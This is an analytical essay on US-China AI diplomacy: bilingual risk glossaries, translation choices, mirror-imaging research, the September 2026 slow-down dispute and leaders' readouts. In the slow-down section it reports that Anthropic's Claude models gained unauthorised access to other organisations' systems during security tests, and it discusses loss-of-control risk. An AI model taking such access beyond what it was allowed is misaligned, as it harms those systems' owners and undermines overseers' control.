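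At a meeting in Munich on 18 February 2024, the US and Chinese teams went through their first six terms, including autonomous weapons, lethality and human-machine interaction. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* recounts that they compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies and didn't try to merge them. Each team then published its own glossary in August 2024. A common glossary would have hidden the disagreements that the teams were trying to find. People still tend to describe the result as a single document. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily article, called it a "shared glossary", and Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, called it a "common" one.

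The fourteen members of the Chinese working group included two academics from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. They were closer to the armed forces than the scientists who promoted China's AI safety institute. Even so, neither glossary is binding, and the Americans note in theirs that official policy takes precedence over their definitions.

The teams turned to risk at their twelfth round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025. They proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its glossary a month later. One was "existential risk", which the American experts define as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of the world's population or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment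 unusable. That threshold is well short of the extinction MIRI has in mind, so two American groups can also mean different things by the same term. In January 2026 Brookings added one more term, and CISS posted a bilingual paper on "loss of control" (失控) the same day.

### Where the definitions differ

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | No single test; sorts these weapons into "unacceptable" ones to ban and "acceptable" ones to regulate |
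| Meaningful human control | Operators decide consciously, know enough to judge whether the action is lawful, and have training and a tested weapon | People confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
| Artificial intelligence | The ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence | Theories, methods, technologies and applications that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence |
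| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | The system departs from the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The difference over autonomous weapons has the largest consequences. The American definition, from Directive 3000.09, includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The Chinese experts rely on a 2022 government working paper, in which China counts a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody can stop it after activation. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets but has an abort button is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, but China could class it as acceptable. If Chinese diplomats call for a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons and Americans think they mean all autonomous weapons, the Americans will overestimate what China is offering to give up.

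The American and Chinese definitions of meaningful human control are each stricter in one respect. The Americans took theirs from a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. A commander could probably satisfy that definition by launching a well-tested weapon into an area he knows well and letting it choose among the targets there. The Chinese experts seem to want somebody to confirm again before the strike. But they set no standard for what that person must know, so an operator who approves every recommendation within seconds might meet their definition. Ding and Jiang described this danger when they wrote about Israel's Lavender system.

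The CISS group also notes that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' phrase, not an official military term. The Pentagon's directive doesn't rely on it either and instead sets a standard of human judgment. Outsiders who judge both militaries by this phrase are using a test neither has officially adopted.

The difference in how the two sides define artificial intelligence matters less, because few people probably consult either glossary before reacting to a statement. The American definition covers what machines can do, while the Chinese one also includes the theory and methods behind them. An American official who talks about restricting China's access to AI may mean certain military capabilities, but a Chinese reader using the CISS definition could take the same words as an attack on Chinese science. That reading fits the 2021 position paper's complaint about barriers to scientific exchange.

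Differing definitions of "loss of control" could cause a practical problem. If a military logistics program started pursuing the wrong goal and its operators noticed and shut it down, they would have lost control of it by the Chinese definition but probably not by the American one. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the CISS paper, found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. He also includes cases in which terrorists use a model to learn about nuclear or biological weapons, which many Americans would call misuse. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Duty officers using different definitions could disagree about whether an incident had occurred.

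### Super intelligence

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the American government would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, and that he hoped other countries would too. The Chinese news site Guancha, citing AFP, reported that he thought the new name sounded better and was more accurate. He thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound "fake". Three days later, the White House said in a fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

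The published Chinese text does not support this. Xinhua's Chinese list of eight outcomes uses 人工智能, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, for both the new dialogue and the incident channel. The list does not contain 超级智能 (super intelligence), and none of its eight points concerns a change of name. The English version, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence (AI)".

On 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was asked about the discrepancy and said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the Americans' choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In the ministry's Chinese answer, the word for "choice of term" is 提法 (tífǎ), which means a way of putting something. In Chinese politics it also means an official formulation, which party officials choose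 carefully. By referring to 美方的提法, "the American side's formulation", the ministry attributed the term to the United States. The spokesperson added that the parties could talk further and "seek consensus", which suggests that the two presidents had not already reached one.

The ministry neither confirmed nor contradicted the White House's account. Xi may have said something polite that the American staff wrote down as agreement. Either way, China did not adopt the term in what it published.

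Chinese officials also had a practical reason to avoid the term. 超级智能, like "superintelligence" in English, already refers to AI that far exceeds human ability, so a 超级智能 dialogue would sound like one about machines that don't exist yet. (The CISS experts had used the abbreviation SI for swarm intelligence in their 2024 glossary.) Ryan Hass of Brookings remarked in January 2025 that his Chinese colleagues in the Track II talks seemed more sceptical than the American side about when artificial general intelligence would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all.

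Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, offered two explanations. One was that Chinese thinkers see intelligence as an endless process of learning from experience. The other was that many Chinese companies concentrate on applications. The second seems more useful, since the West also has an empiricist tradition.

The new name also makes American restraint statements harder to interpret. If Washington promises to keep super intelligence under human control, a foreign reader must now work out whether the promise covers every chatbot and targeting program or only machines more intelligent than people.

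### One sentence in two translations

A sentence from the second version of TC260's framework shows how much a translator can change. Li quotes it in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Here are its last three clauses in two English versions.

| Chinese | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 确保技术演进安全、可靠、可控 | Make sure that the technology evolves safely, reliably and controllably | Make sure that technological development is secure, dependable and under control |
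| 严防威胁人类生存发展的失控风险 | strictly guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's survival and development | take strict precautions against uncontrolled risks to people's subsistence and development |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | and see that AI always remains under human control | and keep AI under people's control at all times |

"Subsistence" in version B is the standard official English translation of 生存 in Chinese statements on human rights, where the government often speaks of a right to subsistence.

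An American official who received version A would infer that Chinese regulators share Western AI researchers' fear that a powerful system might escape its makers' control and endanger everyone. The official might suggest a meeting between the two countries' testing experts. Version B looks like the work of a cybersecurity committee that wants technology the state can supervise without disrupting the economy. An official who received it would expect censorship and trouble for foreign suppliers, and would probably send it to the trade lawyers.

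Version A fits the context better. The sentence is under a heading about preventing loss of control, and these clauses directly follow a mention of "value alignment", the research field concerned with giving AI the right goals. Elsewhere in the framework, the committee describes an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found more discussion of catastrophic risks in this version than in the first. The CISS translators chose "safe".

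But version B is defensible, especially for the first clause. The 2024 CISS glossary translates a similar formula about weapons as "secure, reliable, manageable". "Manageable" sounds much weaker than "controllable", so an American could easily conclude that China had chosen a softer standard for its weapons than for its chatbots. An official who saw only the first clause, perhaps in a press summary, could not tell which version was right.

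### What better definitions would settle

Some of these misunderstandings are easy to fix. Translators can print 安全 in brackets and explain which sense they chose. Diplomats can ask whether a proposed ban would cover a weapon with an abort button. The two governments could attach a list of examples to the incident channel, so nobody has to settle the meaning of "loss of control" during an emergency. American officials could specify when "super intelligence" means all AI.

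Better translation would not resolve most of the quarrel. Zhu and Su understood the American principles well enough in 2023, and their main objection was to the people who wrote them. Wong and Fedasiuk know that Chinese regulators treat political content as a matter of 安全, and a clearer translation would only confirm what they dislike. The Pentagon deliberately chose the word "judgment" over "control". "Judgment" lets commanders make the important decision before a weapon is launched, and a Chinese negotiator who fully understood the difference might still want a person to confirm the strike.

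The Track II teams also agreed, without common definitions, that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao blamed the slow progress more on politics than on vocabulary, and said new sanctions made the meetings harder. The cyberspace accusations that Lu described would probably have continued even with an agreed definition of "responsible", because the governments still had no good way to check each other's actions.

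## Mirror-imaging: judging the rival by one's own politics

People who agree on what a pledge means can still disagree about why a government made it. To guess the motive, an outsider has to imagine how foreign officials argue and decide, and will probably imagine them doing it the way officials at home do. Intelligence analysts use the term "mirror-imaging" for the mistake of assuming that a rival reasons, argues and is organised like one's own side.

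The best-known warning against mirror-imaging is in Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. Heuer thought analysts tend to fill gaps in the evidence by asking what the United States would do in the other country's place. In 1977, for example, American agencies had signs of a nuclear test site in South Africa, which went on to build six bombs. Many analysts, especially those who knew little about the country, dismissed the signs because they couldn't think of an enemy South Africa would use a bomb against.

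Heuer accepted that analysts sometimes have only their own experience to go on. They get into trouble when they forget that they are guessing. On AI, the guess is often about how the other country makes decisions. An American may expect worried Chinese scientists to campaign in public, and take their silence for indifference. A Chinese analyst may assume that a famous American executive wouldn't publish a plan for dealing with China without official approval.

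### Two related errors

The phrase "mirror image" also has an older meaning, in which two rivals hold similar distorted views of each other. Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke conversational Russian, visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them". Each side thought the other was the aggressor. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) finds the same pattern today between the United States and China, which describe each other as expansionist and exploitative.

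Bronfenbrenner's Russians didn't assume that Americans were like themselves, so they were not mirror-imaging in Heuer's sense. Their reasoning was closer to what psychologists call an attribution error, explaining a rival's conduct by its bad character and one's own by circumstances. Abbe cites experiments in which Americans listened to a speaker who was paid to argue a position and still assumed that he believed it.

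Officials make this error too. In 2003 the American authorities in Iraq assumed that senior members of the Ba'ath Party must be loyal to Saddam Hussein and purged them, which made it much harder to build a stable government. Abbe thinks Americans could misjudge Chinese soldiers in the same way, since some join the Communist Party mainly to advance their careers.

Accusations of mirror-imaging are common on both sides of the AI dispute. According to The National Interest's *Washington's Willful Blind Spot on China*, American politicians blame tensions almost entirely on China's nature and rarely concede that Beijing might be reacting to American policy. Ding and Jiang, the Chinese scholars who warned about AI in American nuclear systems, expected similar technology to make Chinese forces steadier.

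People can also think less of an offer simply because a rival made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called this reactive devaluation. In the 1980s they and their colleagues stopped passers-by in the San Francisco area and described a plan to halve the superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons immediately, then phase out the rest over about fifteen years. The plan was Mikhail Gorbachev's, but the researchers told some people it came from Ronald Reagan and others it came from unnamed strategy experts.

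When people thought the plan was Reagan's, 90 percent considered it even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 percent when they thought it was the experts' and 44 percent when they thought it was Gorbachev's. The terms were identical, so the gap came from the name. Some of that gap may have been sensible, because the author's interests are a clue for someone who knows little about missiles. But it also means that a fair offer from a rival starts at a large disadvantage.

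The three errors call for different corrections. Suppose China proposes a joint limit on AI in nuclear command systems. An American who assumes that the Chinese army has already given the idea the kind of legal review the Pentagon would require is mirror-imaging, and needs to learn more about the Chinese army. An American who thinks Beijing proposed the limit because communists are deceitful needs to consider the pressures on Beijing. An American who rejects the proposal but would have welcomed the same text from Britain only needs to reread it with the country's name covered.

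### Survey experiments in the two countries

The most relevant experiment is Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), which ran parallel surveys of the Chinese and American publics to find out whether ordinary people think in ways that feed the security dilemma Xiao described. It also tested the usual remedy, which is to ask people to look at the situation from the other side.

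According to Abbe's summary, the researchers collected the data in 2016 using two imaginary conflicts, one in the South China Sea and one around Hawaii. Respondents in both countries attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. The Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than the Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

Perspective-taking worked as a remedy only among the American respondents. Americans who first considered the Chinese point of view became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. Chinese respondents who first considered the American one became more willing to escalate, because they took conciliation for weakness. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek conclude that scholars have oversold perspective-taking, which can backfire when people feel that their goals or identity are threatened.

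Chinese culture may not explain this. Abbe describes a study in Zhejiang province in which students divided money with a partner, with no foreigners involved. Thinking about the partner's perspective made students send more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. If you already believe someone is out to beat you, imagining his thoughts in detail will probably give you more reasons to believe it.

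The American result may also be out of date. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and Abbe suspects that Americans might now react more like the Chinese respondents did. American opinion has softened a little since that peak. In 2026, 27 percent had a favourable view of China, up from 14 percent in 2023, but 71 percent still had an unfavourable one.

Later work suggests that these fears are hard to reduce. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded respondents of things that should calm them, according to international relations theory: defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, nuclear weapons deter attack, and the other side is also afraid. None of these reminders lowered the perceived threat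 much.

The last reminder matters most here because much well-meaning advice about AI amounts to telling each government that the other is also worried. Bell and Quek's result suggests that this won't accomplish much by itself.

People may also be bad at understanding a worry they don't share. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group rated the ways climate change or illegal immigration might do harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other had to guess how people who were concerned about the issue would answer.

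The guessers who shared the worried people's view that the issue was dangerous were fairly accurate. The others' guesses fell within the range of real answers less often than random guesses would have, although their wrong guesses were closer than random ones. They seem to have tried, but with a mistaken idea of what the worried people were like. Sharing a party or ideology mattered less than sharing a sense of danger, and thinking about the other people's emotions first didn't help.

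Landau-Wells studied Americans guessing about other Americans, with no rivalry between governments and no secrecy. Guessing about foreigners is presumably harder. An American who doesn't regard unrest against the Communist Party as a danger will struggle to see why a Chinese official fears a fake video. A Chinese official who thinks runaway AI happens only in films will have the same trouble understanding an American executive's fear of his own product.

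### When assuming similarity helps

Several studies that Abbe reviews show that people who don't assume foreigners are like themselves may rely on stereotypes instead. In one, American adults said they would prefer both sides to reduce military activity in the South China Sea, but thought Chinese citizens would prefer that China alone escalate. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people's preferences were like their own, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate.

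In another study, British and American students overestimated how strongly Chinese students held collectivist values, which were close to their own. American adults made better estimates after researchers prompted them to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student. Moderate mirror-imaging can therefore correct a stereotype, and an analyst who emphasises how different China is may be more mistaken than one who assumes some similarity.

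Abbe thinks Chinese observers have a slight advantage in understanding Americans, partly because East Asians in laboratory studies pay more attention to circumstances when they explain behaviour. In one experiment, a partner asked participants to move objects on a grid, some of which the partner couldn't see. Sixty-five percent of the Americans, but only one Chinese participant, asked for clarification or moved the wrong object at least once. However, a similar test found the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults. Moving objects on a grid is also very different from interpreting an arms proposal. In Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's surveys, which did involve a rival, the Chinese respondents were no more charitable than the Americans.

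### What public samples show about officials

None of the people in these surveys negotiates for a government. Officials might reason better because they have secret intelligence and expert staff, but Kertzer found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between elites and the public. His 2022 article, *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, pooled 162 pairs of experimental results in which researchers had given the same test to members of a political elite and to the public. Many of the gaps in political attitudes came from who the elites were, not from what they knew about the subject.

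Governments interpret foreign pledges in committees, but working in groups doesn't seem to help either. In three large experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and other biases that favour hawkish choices. A 2025 study found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information.

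Experts can also misjudge people they live among. Kertzer and his co-authors compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They relied mainly on stereotypes and less on projecting their own views. If they can misread their own voters despite plenty of polls, they can surely misread the Chinese government.

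*The Damocles Delusion*, which draws on experiments in China and the United States and a survey of Russian elites, offers some evidence that a sense of national power makes people more likely to see threats, because they rely more on gut feeling. This may apply to officials in Washington and Beijing, since both governments think of themselves as powerful.

American officials and advisers don't all think alike. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex 2024) draws on a survey of nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals and more than 50 interviews about China. It found noticeably diverse opinions, although many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", the inflation of hawkish views. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston 2026) also disputes the conventional wisdom that Americans agree about competing with China. A Chinese reader who takes one American's view as Washington's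 will often be wrong, and career pressure may help to hide the disagreement.

Comparable evidence on serving Chinese officials is very scarce because foreign researchers can rarely survey them. The Chinese samples show how citizens react to an imaginary crisis, which is weak evidence of how ministry officials in Beijing would react to a real proposal, though officials read many of the same newspapers as other citizens.

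### The slow-down dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 both governments had to respond to a real proposal. Leading American developers had been reporting alarming results for weeks. OpenAI said on 1 September that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. On 9 September Anthropic said its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests.

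That weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", meaning slower development of the most advanced models everywhere. He said it would "require cooperation with China", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In Reuters' account, which the *Global Times* repeated, he also said democratic countries should slow down only as far as they could while preserving American companies' lead over China.

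China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on Monday 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). Lim writes that Amodei had also presented AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Lim thinks Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set standards.

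State media were less diplomatic and called the idea a "Cold War playbook". In the *Global Times* article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen Qingrui (2026) collected similar complaints from Chinese experts. Xin Qiang, an Americanist at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages". Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said American pressure would not constrain China's progress.

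President Trump didn't want a slow-down. On 13 September he compared AI's critics to "very negative forces", said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, and argued that whoever wins the race "wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress wouldn't take the lead on regulating AI safety, and called losing the American edge a national security threat. Later that month Trump said that efforts to constrain AI would benefit only China.

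Beijing feared that a slow-down would preserve the American lead, and Trump feared that it would help China. They cannot both be right about the same arrangement, but Trump may have been thinking of an agreement that American companies would obey and Chinese ones would break, whereas Chinese critics were thinking of one that everybody obeyed while the Americans were ahead. Abbe cites research on a "fixed-pie" bias, which leads American negotiators to assume that whatever suits the other side must hurt their own.

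### A company's proposal or a state's strategy

Chinese commentators would have been mirror-imaging if they had assumed that Amodei spoke for Washington. In China, the head of a leading AI company would be taking a serious risk if he published his own terms for a global agreement while the president was saying the opposite. A Chinese reader might therefore suppose that American officials had encouraged Amodei and that Trump's objections were staged.

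Chen Qingrui's article doesn't make that mistake. He reported Trump's and Johnson's resistance to a slow-down at some length before turning to Amodei, and he wrote of a "widening US debate", so his readers could easily see that Trump and Amodei disagreed. He argued that Americans on both sides of the debate put competition with China first, and his quotations support him. Trump gave China as his reason for refusing to slow down, and Amodei made his slow-down conditional on staying ahead of China.

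The article is less careful about motive. Xin said American policymakers were paying more attention to containing China, while safety and long-term risks were in danger of being pushed aside. That is a fair criticism of Trump's remarks, but it fits Amodei badly because he wanted to give up some speed for safety. An American company that wanted only to contain China could have argued for going faster.

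Guo didn't quote the proposal, and his sentence was too general to show whether he was criticising the essay, the whole American debate, or both. When a foreign ministry replies to a company's chief executive, it also makes the proposal seem more official than it was.

The Chinese critics were mostly right about the terms, though the effect on China differs between parts of the proposal. Suppose American companies were nine months ahead. If they slowed down alone and ended the slowdown while still ahead, they might use six of those months for testing. China would then be only three months behind, so this part of the plan would help it. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay nine months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Xin's complaint about locking in advantages is accurate in that second case.

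Neither case would let China catch up, and Amodei had said why he didn't want it to. Even a government with no psychological bias could refuse a treaty that would keep it in second place. The News International quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

Reactive devaluation may still have played some part. Nobody has tested this by offering Beijing the same terms under another name, as the researchers did with Gorbachev's plan. Chinese officials have said similar things about the danger. In Shanghai two months earlier, Xi had warned about loss of control, and China's internet regulator released an updated risk framework at the beginning of September. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported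 on the day of Guo's reply that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic described. But Xi never proposed that China slow down or accept a permanent deficit, so the difference in Beijing's response could be due to the terms as easily as to who proposed them.

Chinese readers had already seen these arguments presented more sympathetically. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese online media coverage of four Western essays about very advanced AI, including an earlier one by Amodei. The coverage often presented the risks as urgent and credible, and it often left out the US-China rivalry. In September, the rivalry was the main story. The difference in outlets may explain part of the change, since the *Global Times* is much more combative than a technology blog.

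### Control and speed

Americans made their own assumptions about China that month. The journalist Derek Thompson kept hearing the same argument, that the United States should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), he complains that people in the industry often say they aren't China experts and then defend a strategy that depends on what China will do.

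Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington research group, thinks Americans misunderstand the Chinese debate about AI. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 29 September 2026), she argues that the American debate is between safety and speed, while the main Chinese debate is between control and speed. In her account, Americans argue about what a model might do, whether it could escape oversight, and how much evidence a company should need before releasing it. Chinese officials worry that as AI spreads through society it will weaken the Communist Party's command of information, data and social order. By speed they mostly mean how fast businesses and the public adopt AI, and only partly how fast the best models improve.

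Lee's best evidence is a signed essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's civilian intelligence service. Chen published it in September in a cybersecurity magazine affiliated with the internet regulator. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen named six main risks, including a threat to the regime's security.

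According to Lee's summary, he started with politics, writing that hostile forces could use synthetic audio and video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare" and deepen social divisions. A convincing fake about a senior leader might spread quickly and set off unrest. His remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology. He didn't propose slowing AI down. Lee concludes that, for him, security makes further development politically possible.

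Lee finds the same division in the bureaucracy. Chen Yixin's ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, favor control. The state planning commission and the industry ministry favor speed, and are carrying out the "AI+" initiative, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee admits that the division is imperfect, because the industry ministry helped to issue rules on labelling AI content and the internet regulator supervises the body behind China's safety framework.

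Lee also describes a smaller community whose worries about frontier models Americans would recognise. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has set "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for such risks without publishing the results. Lee thinks this community has far less power than the security and industrial ministries. Chinese developers usually fear breaking the rules on political content more than dangerous capabilities, because a violation could put them out of business. She finds little argument for restraint in published Chinese military doctrine.

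If she is right, an American who offers China a slower race is offering something none of the powerful ministries has asked for. CNA's version of the *How China is preparing* report (2026) says that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, so China's refusal is not proof that it is racing recklessly towards superintelligence. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. That confidence makes more sense for a system in a Chinese data centre than for an open model that people have already copied onto computers around the world.

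One weakness in Lee's argument is that Chen Yixin, as minister of state security, is responsible for dealing with threats to the regime, so his essay was always likely to put them first. Similarly, a Chinese analyst who summed up the American debate from a speech by the director of the FBI would hear a lot about spies and hackers and very little about runaway models. Chen's essay is strong evidence of what his ministry wants, but weaker evidence that control is the dominant concern everywhere else.

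An expert interviewed by the China Media Project in 2024 thought Beijing already saw AI governance as a question of national power, and no longer mainly as a matter of managing public opinion that it could leave to the internet regulator. If so, that would add international competition to Lee's picture and make it more like the American one.

On 16 November, after Lee wrote, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Editors who cared only about regime security had no need to print this warning, so it weakens Lee's claim about what Chinese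 officials fear. But the article didn't call for a slowdown, which supports her claim about speed.

She also simplifies the American side. A debate between safety and speed describes the argument among AI companies and researchers fairly well, but Trump and Johnson were talking mostly about beating China. Before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He was right that Beijing didn't want to slow down, but wrong if he meant that it wanted to leave AI alone, because Chinese regulators were adding rules throughout the year.

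Looking for a Chinese "debate" can also mislead Americans. In the United States, a policy that frightens people usually produces lawsuits, campaigns and hostile columns, so an American may take their absence in China for approval. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the Chinese debate is quiet because of control, not consent. Lee's two camps include only people who are allowed to speak. Other Chinese people may fear the technology for different reasons, and foreigners would have trouble finding out.

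### When distrust is accurate

Americans and Chinese may distrust each other's statements because the statements don't deserve trust, rather than because of bias. Biden's policy on military AI barely outlived his presidency, and China signed a text against mass surveillance but continued the practice. Experience gives each side reason to doubt the other's next pledge.

The surveys can't refute this. When both publics call their own side defensive and the other side aggressive, at least one must be wrong, but the answers don't show which. One public could be right, or both could be half right. In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, the scholar Van Jackson blames the security bureaucracies in both countries for encouraging mistrust, but he doubts that either government's intentions are purely defensive.

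An analyst can also reason correctly and still distrust a rival after it issues a restraint statement. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival means to limit its military AI. She expects a sincere government to issue such a statement 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 80 percent of the time, because statements are easy to make. After reading the statement, she should raise her estimate only to about 33 percent (0.27 divided by 0.83). The numbers are invented, but her estimate should change little whenever sincere and insincere governments are about equally likely to issue the statement.

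New evidence distinguishes this analyst from a biased one. If the rival gives up something valuable, she should revise her estimate substantially, while a biased analyst will find a new selfish motive for the concession. Some Chinese critics did this when they explained both American support for a declaration and American refusal to sign one by the same wish to stay ahead.

Analysts can also be right to distrust a rival government's motives but wrong to assume that it works like their own. A Chinese analyst could be right that Washington wants to stay ahead in AI and wrong to think that Amodei was carrying out its plan. By the time Guo spoke, Trump had said publicly that he didn't want the industry to slow down, which counted heavily against a state strategy but gave Beijing no reason to like Amodei's terms any better.

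## How each government reported the leaders' agreements, 2024 to 2026

After each of four meetings since November 2024, one or both governments reported that the presidents had reached some understanding about AI. Analysts who distrust the other country's statements can at least compare the two governments' accounts of the same conversation.

An official who writes in a readout that "the two leaders affirmed" something is also speaking for the other government, which can object. If the official writes only that his own president called for it, the other government has not committed to anything.

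| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same point, at the end of the main text |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the White House fact sheet | Both leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
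| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in an interview: both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to stay under human control; nothing on military use |

### Lima: a sentence about nuclear weapons

In the best-known US-China agreement on AI, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). That sentence of the readout doesn't mention AI, but the White House put it between one on improving AI safety and one on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

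Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters the same day that the leaders' statement was the first of its kind by the two countries (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*). Asked how urgent the threat was, he said he didn't think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and thought they had to "start somewhere".

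Two months earlier, China had declined to support the text of the Seoul REAIM summit, largely because of a similar passage. When a reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan left that for Beijing to explain and said only that the two governments "did not have this agreement at Woodside", where the presidents had met in 2023. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that China had objected in Seoul more to the setting than to the substance. The Seoul text came from a large summit hosted by an American ally, while in Lima China settled the wording with Washington as an equal.

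A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described another sign of reluctance. Chinese officials put the statement on nuclear weapons in the last sentence of the main body of their readout, and earlier reports suggested that the Americans had been pushing for it. I don't put much weight on the sentence's position.

 The White House had also put AI after drugs and military communications.

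Chinese officials published the shared pledge in the same readout as a harsher, general complaint about broken American promises. Xi warned that if the United States "always says one thing but does another", it would damage its image and undermine trust.

### Beijing: a dialogue that only one side announced

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated 17 May, lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed listings for more than 400 beef plants, but does not mention AI.

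Two days later, in answer to a question, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He added that the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together on developing and governing the technology.

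The White House fact sheet left out other important matters besides AI safety. The omission alone therefore does not show that the White House was embarrassed to be discussing AI safety with China, as a suspicious Chinese reader could conclude, or that Beijing wanted to look like the responsible power, as a suspicious American could. China's commerce ministry had reported mutual tariff cuts a day earlier, but the White House did not mention tariffs, as Fortune (2026) noted. The fact sheet also left out Taiwan, which reportedly featured prominently in the private talks, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*.

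The fact sheet mostly lists things China had agreed to buy or allow, and a promise to hold talks doesn't fit well on such a list. The omission of AI talks suggests that the White House didn't think they would impress its intended readers, but it is weak evidence that nobody in the administration cared about them.

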